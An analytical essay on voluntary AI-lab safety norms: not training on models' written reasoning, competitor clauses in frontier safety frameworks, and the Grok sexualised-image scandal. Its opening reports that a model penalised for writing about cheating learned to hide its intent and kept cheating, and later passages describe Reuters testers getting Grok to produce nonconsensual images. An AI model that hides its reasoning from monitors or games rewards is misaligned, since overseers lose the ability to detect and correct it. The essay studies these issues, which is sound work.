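Since July 2025, several AI labs have treated it as good practice not to score a model's written reasoning during training, but it is almost impossible to check from outside whether they do this. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score, so scoring the reasoning can teach a model to hide those signs. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers described an experiment in which they marked a model down for writing about cheating. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. That July, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations urged developers to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring.

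A lab has reasons to break this norm. Scoring the reasoning can make it shorter and more pleasant for customers to read, and it can seem like an easy way to get rid of bad behaviour. Outsiders would struggle to notice. Neither government pledge mentions the practice, and although the Transparency Index covers whether users can see a model's intermediate text, none of its 100 questions is specifically about whether the lab trained on it. Reading the reasoning doesn't help much either, because scoring it can teach a model to hide its plans, and such a model may write the same innocent text as a well-behaved one.

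With the textbook payoffs of the repeated game, a lab with a discount factor of 0.9 would follow the norm if rivals noticed a breach within six periods, but not if they took seven. If rivals never notice breaches, fear of their response cannot deter any lab from breaking the norm.

But this calculation leaves out the lab's own benefit. A lab that spoils its models' reasoning by training on it loses one of its better ways of catching misbehaviour in its own systems, whatever its rivals do. It therefore has a reason to keep the reasoning out of training even without rivals, just as it would back up its servers. The incentive is weaker than for backups, though, because a neater product can earn money immediately, while much of the benefit of catching a misbehaving model goes to other people.

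Labs can also break this norm by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let its scoring code see the written reasoning in a minority of training episodes, affecting several Claude models. Outsiders had no practical way to discover this. Anthropic looked for the error and published it, which exposed the company to criticism that a lab that never checked would avoid. A list of known breaches therefore mostly reflects which labs check and report. Outside evaluators would be better able to judge whether labs keep the norm if they could inspect the training code, much as Fudenberg and Koh suggest for progress that labs hide from one another, but neither the White House nor the Seoul pledge gives anyone the right to see that code.

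## Safety frameworks that let a lab respond to its competitors

Each company that kept its Seoul pledge wrote its own safety framework. Most frameworks follow an if-then pattern, in which a lab whose model can do a certain dangerous thing must have certain safeguards before it goes further. Several labs have added a competitor clause, which covers what they will do if a rival builds an equally dangerous model without the safeguards. Depending on how these clauses are worded, one careless lab could release several others from their promises.

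### OpenAI's four conditions

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds, High and Critical: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help with making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified what those should be. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

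Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI allows itself to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
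- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI can take rivals into account without meeting them. Before a release, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, partly by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a dangerous model is already on sale elsewhere, the committee could decide that modest safeguards are sufficient without lowering any formal requirement. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarise or redact that reasoning, so outsiders might not learn how much a rival's conduct affected the decision.

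### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI.

The 2023 text of Anthropic's promise allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. From October 2024, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later.

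On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the general promise to pause. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

The two lists differ most for the most capable models. For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to argue strongly that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan lists work it will do, such as ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development and regular tests of how its models behave. Anthropic could do all of this and still fall short of its recommendation. But for models that help amateurs make known biological weapons,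 it promises to maintain or strengthen its existing protections and expects to meet the industry standard.

People disagree about whether this broke a promise. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader conceded that an earlier explanation of such commitments was not explicit about a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read a pledge to delay "if needed" as applying only when rivals also delayed. Anthropic's own account supports this reading. Its new policy describes the old one as a commitment to make its own models acceptably safe regardless of what other developers did. The 2024 footnote shows that this description is slightly too simple, but the exception it made was narrow and pausing remained the default.

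### When Anthropic would delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out the company's remaining commitments to delay in an appendix on competitors. The wording below comes from version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. The commitments all concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

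| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as long as needed, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors that have, or will soon have, such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
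| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix makes no commitment for cases where a close competitor's safeguards are weak or outsiders can't judge them. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and it now says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. But rivals can't plan around a pause that Anthropic may or may not choose.

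OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it confirms that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic must delay only if it has evidence that it is well ahead or that its close rivals are careful. Labs usually know little about one another's precautions, and without that information OpenAI's requirements stay in force but Anthropic's commitments to delay do not apply.

Anthropic's requirement for evidence about all of its competitors is also hard to meet. Suppose it has four close competitors and is 90 per cent sure that each is careful. If its doubts about them are independent, it can be only 66 per cent sure that all four are (0.9⁴). To be 90 per cent sure of all four, it would have to be more than 97 per cent sure of each.

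### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 has the vaguest competitor clause. The company recommends some safeguards to the whole industry and says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The framework sets no test for deciding that others have fallen short and doesn't require the company to announce a change. Google DeepMind (2025) later gave more detail on how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and in April 2026 it added a further set of capability levels to track in some areas. The company already had its competitor clause when it made both changes, so having one doesn't stop a lab from tightening its rules.

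The thresholds in Meta's framework, also from February 2025, include a comparison with rivals. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already made the same scenario possible, Meta's model might no longer meet that condition, so a rival's release could relax Meta's rule without any change to its text.

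OpenAI and Anthropic measure biological weapons risk against the technology of a fixed year, so a competitor's dangerous release today doesn't change the threshold. OpenAI asks how much a model adds to the tools available in 2021. In its definition of models that could help develop novel weapons, Anthropic compares them with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A lab that wants to relax its safeguards has to do so openly, by invoking the clause that lets it respond to competitors.

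xAI needed no competitor clause to break its own limit on dishonest answers, and a lab that can excuse a breach like that has little use for a formal exemption.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy, and what critics say

In its February announcement, Anthropic admitted that parts of its original plan had not worked. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its tests often could not show whether a model had reached one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such trials end.

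Anthropic's two further reasons were that politicians in Washington had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards alone. On the second point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which calls its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

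The policy also includes the more general argument that if one lab pauses while others press on with weak protections, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

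The defenders' best argument is that these frameworks are more honest, because a promise that a company would not keep misleads the governments and rivals that rely on it. Anthropic published an explanation when it replaced its promise. It also committed to saying when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. A lab that only compared its models with others could call them safe enough without mentioning how dangerous the whole field had become.

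Critics can reply that the honesty argument fits some commitments better than others. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause without its rivals' cooperation, because any company can stop training a model, whereas no single company can build security that defeats a leading state's hackers. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so no rival's defection had forced it to act.

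The change may also weaken the signal to the labs that copied Anthropic's 2023 policy. OpenAI's framework acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework informed its choice of which risks to track. Labs that copy one another's safeguards may also copy the exemptions. There is no sign yet that Anthropic's rewrite had this effect, partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had competitor clauses.

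The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if Anthropic paused. Anthropic thinks a leading lab does more good by staying in front. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic pushes others to race too when it races to stay ahead, and that the safety standards it hopes they will copy are still "woefully inadequate".

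### What happens when a rival is careless

To see how the clauses would work, suppose a lab called Delta releases a model that can help amateurs make biological weapons, with filters that are easy to get around.

OpenAI would first have to confirm both facts. If Delta had published the model's weights, OpenAI could test the model directly, and there would be few safeguards to dispute. If Delta sold access through a website, OpenAI could try to jailbreak the model but could not see whether Delta was watching for dangerous users and closing their accounts. The "rigorously confirm" standard would be hard to meet unless OpenAI decided that a few successful jailbreaks were enough.

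OpenAI's leadership would make that decision on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. Delta would have no right to reply, and no outsider would have to agree that Delta had fallen short. The clause also sets no deadline for OpenAI to act.

The clause also doesn't specify when OpenAI must restore its safeguards. It does require OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, though, and on a natural reading that requirement continues after OpenAI lowers its safeguards. If Delta repaired its filters in June, OpenAI would have to strengthen its own to remain more protective. But nobody is assigned to check Delta again, and OpenAI would have to notice the improvement and act against its commercial interest.

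Delta's release would not trigger Anthropic's appendix, because Anthropic promised to keep its protections against biological weapons whatever its rivals do. The appendix would matter if Delta were about to build a model that could automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic had strong evidence that all its other close competitors were careful, and so had to match their precautions or delay. If Delta kept its own precautions secret, Anthropic would no longer have such evidence about every close competitor, and its duty to delay would lapse.

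Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would then decide whether to go ahead. If the comparison with competitors played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, would also have to approve. If industry-wide risk was high and Anthropic relied partly on that comparison, it would have to publish what it knew about rivals' safeguards and what it had done to seek regulation. These explanations go into Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, although some new models require an earlier analysis. If Delta later produced strong evidence of its safeguards, the duty to match or delay would return automatically, which is an advantage over OpenAI's clause.

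### Does a competitor clause steady a norm?

In the repeated game, each lab keeps testing because if it stopped, the other would too. A published clause makes this kind of threat explicit. A lab thinking of cutting its safeguards would know that OpenAI might do the same, and that any commercial advantage could be brief. Conditional promises are also easier to make, since a lab unwilling to promise to pause alone may promise to pause if others do.

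But OpenAI's threat to relax its safeguards deters only a rival that expects to be worse off if that happens. Delta might be glad of the change because it would face less criticism. OpenAI has also said only that it "could" adjust, so Delta can't be sure it would. If OpenAI did carry out the threat, the public would suffer much of the harm.

OpenAI's condition on overall risk does not fully solve this problem, because each lab judges only its own change. Suppose Delta's model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 to 3 per cent, and every other lab that lowers its safeguards to just above Delta's level adds 0.2 percentage points. Each lab could argue that adding 0.2 points to 3 per cent was not a meaningful increase. If five labs lowered their safeguards, the chance would reach 4 per cent, and together they would have added half as much risk as Delta.

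The weakest lab's safeguards also determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. If protection could be scored out of 100 and the weakest lab scored 20, OpenAI could drop from 80 to 21. If that lab then dropped to 10, OpenAI could drop to 11. Anthropic's list of things it will do regardless of competitors would not change in either case, although Anthropic can revise it.

If every lab adopted Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals, they would face a version of the stag hunt. Once all of them were known to be careful, each would have to stay careful or delay, but if none were careful, the promise would require nothing of any of them. The clause could therefore help keep labs careful once they all are, but it gives no lab a reason to go first. OpenAI's clause works better at the start, because its safeguards apply until a rival defects, but it works worse after that. A clause that combined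 OpenAI's default with Anthropic's automatic return, and let an outside body decide whether a rival had defected, would probably make the norm more stable than either clause does now.

### No lab has publicly used its clause

No lab has announced that it has lowered its safeguards because of a competitor. The clause that lets OpenAI do this also requires it to announce the change, so the lack of an announcement is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI has not used the clause. It is much weaker evidence that rivals have not influenced the ordinary judgements of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

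OpenAI had an obvious occasion to use the clause in August 2026. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical hacking ability. It tightened security, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training, and paused internal work with Astra wherever that work did not yet meet the new requirements. The company did not mention competitors.

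It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its framework to the letter. It had promised to halt development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it paused only some activities. It could reply that it had only failed to rule out that the model was Critical, and that it had brought in stronger controls at once. The framework leaves that judgement to OpenAI. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports test results that support the rating. A competitor that released an equally capable model with poor safeguards would now meet the description in OpenAI's clause.

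### Anthropic meets its research threshold

Anthropic has come closest to the situation its appendix describes. A model would meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly in large part because AI was doing the research, and the doubling seemed likely to lead to even faster progress.

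Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each tripled in a normal year, the combined gain would be 9 times, and doubled progress would be 9 × 9, or 81 times, in a year. OpenAI sets a higher threshold. It counts self-improvement as Critical if AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and does so for several months. A lab that had tripled its speed could be past Anthropic's threshold but well short of this part of OpenAI's, so the two companies could disagree about whether a rival's model was dangerous enough to matter.

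Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put its acceleration at less than double. METR, a testing organisation with access to a private version of the report, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used the private version's figures to calculate that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

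*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a second METR study, covering October, estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, writing in a personal capacity in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A measurement with a range that wide cannot settle whether the true figure was just under or just over 2. Anthropic had complained about this kind of ambiguity in February.

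On 10 November Anthropic, which was about to list its shares, told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

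Both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear whether the appendix's commitments to delay apply. Those commitments cover a highly capable model that Anthropic has or will imminently have. Anthropic expects future models to meet the threshold, but it has not said which ones or when, or whether any of the situations in the appendix now applies. It would struggle to show that no competitor was close behind, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also has not claimed to have strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. On the public record, then, Anthropic has met its most important threshold without becoming obliged to delay anything.

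### What outsiders can verify

Competitor clauses depend on knowing what rivals do, and Anthropic's dealings with METR show how hard this is even with an outside evaluator. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact any part of an October review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they had changed none of their conclusions. However, they had worked only from the internal report and expected later reviews to have better terms.

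METR had much more access for its study of research acceleration. But it reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern, but it also means that Anthropic has the strongest reason to hide the evidence that a competitor would need to judge it.

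Anthropic has proposed a partial solution. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such figures. If the other leading labs did the same, they could show one another that they were careful without revealing their methods, and Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals might come into force. That promise depends on evidence about the other labs, so Anthropic's figures alone are not enough.

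### A delay that no clause required

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that training moved from November to January. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making later models more capable.

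Six weeks is nearly half the lead over a competitor three months behind, so the delay probably does real harm to the lab's competitive position. It is also in tension with Anthropic's argument in February that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe. Amodei answers that stopping altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable", but that slowing down can still help. A short delay is less likely than a long one to let a less careful lab take the lead.

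Amodei expects rivals to copy good practices because they compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get the job. Amodei is also the only source for most of these conversations.

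Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on slowing down, published in September. Karpf is unimpressed, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race and asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Praising the essay required no sacrifice from Altman or Musk, but a matching delay would. By early December, rivals had had only a few days to decide whether to offer one.

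### Staff who resigned

Employees can punish a lab without waiting for a competitor or a regulator. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

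Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's resignation, but the effect on company policy is harder to establish. Anthropic announced its embedded evaluators, its training delay and its 14-day wait that autumn. It has not attributed any of them to the departures, and the appendix on competitors did not change from its July version.

Resignations may be most useful as a source of information. Robinson knew how OpenAI wrote its safety reports, which outsiders see only when finished. Companies can make it easier or harder for staff to criticize them. Anthropic's policy bars it from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, and employees can report suspected breaches anonymously. But in July Anthropic stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees,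 while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it needed to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew. The change also means fewer people can tell whether the published report leaves out something important.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, urged staff who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. Mass departures would hurt labs that compete hard for researchers, and Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that executives would notice. But a lab that lost its most safety-minded staff would also lose the people most likely to object when it relaxed a safeguard and cited a competitor as the reason.

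## Sexual content: how one provider's break changed its rivals' plans

The large chatbot providers kept to their unwritten rule against pornography for about three years, although it cost them business. Fortune (2025) reported that sexual content had been a top draw for AI tools since 2022, but that the companies that embraced it early had run into legal trouble and abuse.

OpenAI was questioning this convention before its large rivals openly broke it. In May 2024 it published draft rules for its models that raised the possibility of allowing erotica and other adult material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write them, told NPR that the company wanted to start a conversation about whether to always ban erotic text and nude images. Deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people, were "out of the question, period", according to Michigan Public (2024).

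xAI broke with the convention in the summer of 2025. In July it added animated companion characters to its chatbot Grok, including a flirtatious anime-style woman called Ani. In August it gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual images, according to TechSpot.

In October Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the R rating for films, part of the system that replaced Hollywood's Production Code. He also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

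OpenAI announced its plan three months after xAI introduced its companions, which fits a cascade. But the 2024 draft shows that OpenAI already wanted to relax its rules. xAI's example may have made the announcement easier, though neither company has published evidence of this.

### What Grok posted

Users on X can ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and it posts the result in a public reply. Virginia alleged in a lawsuit that xAI opened its image tools to all users in December 2025. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to undress other people soared. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

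Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, produced the best-known figure. AI Forensics published an earlier one in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Group | Images examined | Share | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% | Sexualised images of women |
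| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, published 5 January | 53% | People in minimal clothing |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | 65% | Men, women or children in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similar, or with sexual fluids |

The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, of which 101 appeared to show children. From these counts, it estimated that about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over the 11 days were sexualised, and that 23,338 of those appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

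The figure for children is based on only 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The CCDH also used an AI tool to sort the images, and sorting mistakes would widen that range. It did not look at the prompts, so its figure of 3 million includes invented people and possibly some users who altered photographs of themselves, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* pointed out. The number of victims remains unknown, but three groups using different methods and definitions all found that a very large share of the images were sexual.

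### The promised fix

X first restricted image generation to paying users. On 14 January it barred everyone from using Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothing. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, asking it to put the subjects in sexual or humiliating poses. They told Grok that the subjects had not consented, and sometimes that they were shy or had survived abuse. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27 and 28 January, according to the report carried by The Independent, *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

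Both rounds came after X announced its restrictions, so they don't compare Grok before and after the fix. Reuters could not tell whether the fall reflected a change in the system or chance. If nothing had changed, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

X's fix reduced the flood of images on Grok's public account, but the chatbot still made similar images for users in private. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

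Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. The two parts of the convention therefore fared differently. OpenAI had planned to relax the ban on erotica for consenting adults, but all three companies' models still refused to undress real people without their consent.

### What moved OpenAI

OpenAI postponed its "adult mode" from December to early 2026, then postponed it again at the start of March. On 26 March it confirmed that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The reporting suggests at least six causes, some much better supported than others.

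OpenAI's advisers objected early and unanimously. When the company briefed its eight-member council on wellbeing and AI in January, the members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT, feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it would go ahead anyway, so the advice alone was not enough to stop the plan.

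One practical obstacle was age prediction, which OpenAI bases on users' behaviour. At one point its system classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With around 100 million teenage users a week, that would have let about 12 million into erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no system was foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. By late March the error rate was still reportedly above 10 per cent. Engineers also had trouble training models to write erotica without producing scenes of incest or bestiality.

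Staff questioned whether the product fitted the company's mission of benefiting humanity. One senior employee left because of it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, citing the Financial Times.

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that investors had asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

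The Grok scandal appears in the record mainly through its effect on those investors. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reports that they were "spooked" by what Grok had produced. OpenAI's planned adult mode was quite different, since it would have written only text and could not have undressed anyone in a photograph. The investors apparently worried that the public would not see the difference.

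In March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told staff to pause "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI shut its video app, Sora, the same week it shelved adult mode. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* interpreted the cuts as preparation for going public, and quoted the legal scholar Gus Hurwitz, who called the decision on erotica "simply a pure business decision."

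The timing suggests that Grok was not the decisive cause. In early March, two months after the flood, OpenAI was still saying that adult mode would come. The change of strategy came between that statement and the final decision, which makes it the best explanation for the timing. The scandal and the age errors probably made adult mode an easy project to cut. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment first, and it didn't mention xAI.

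This makes the case weaker evidence of a self-enforcing norm than it first appears. If OpenAI had been short of users in March instead of shifting its focus to businesses, the same scandal might only have delayed the launch.

### Whether the others tightened their rules

OpenAI has not returned to the plan. In September, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

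OpenAI also added protections for minors. In August it began to roll out a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers and to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews technology for families, tested the protections and found that some promised guardrails failed (Harrison Dupré 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). In November OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with guidance for other developers (OpenAI, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). These steps go beyond the Safety by Design commitments that OpenAI had already signed. But it was also under pressure from the lawsuits over teenagers, and it has not linked the new measures to Grok.

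There is no good evidence that Google tightened its rules because of Grok. Gemini had refused all of Reuters's prompts in January, so Google had little to tighten on this point. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond to Reuters. The norm held for Google and Meta in the sense that they carried on as before.

Demand for erotic chatbots remains. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that the large companies' retreat would open the market to smaller, more entrepreneurial firms. If she is right, companies with business customers and a public reputation will still follow the convention, but companies with neither will be much less likely to.

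### What xAI has paid

Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then unblocked it after X announced its January restrictions. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, welcomed the restrictions but kept its investigation open. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that xAI had broken privacy law, according to Mullick (2026), in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*.

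The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. None of the three annual reports X has filed assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Vergnolle adds that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the law over CSAM, it has little chance with harms that people dispute, such as disinformation.

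On 2 December the EU also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). That part of the convention is now law in the EU, but The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

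In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI in January, and California ordered it to stop producing explicit images of people without their consent. Three teenagers in Tennessee sued. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, and New Mexico sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX, on 1 December, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). The state cases are too new for any ruling. SpaceX estimated its Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in its IPO filing, Clubic reported.

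Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges in a complaint that Musk's companies "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to promote a lagging product, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. The allegation depends on there being an industry standard, and that standard consists largely of what OpenAI, Google, Meta and others do voluntarily, so the rivals' conduct becomes evidence. If a court accepts the argument, each firm that keeps such a norm will make it riskier for another to drop it. SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool.

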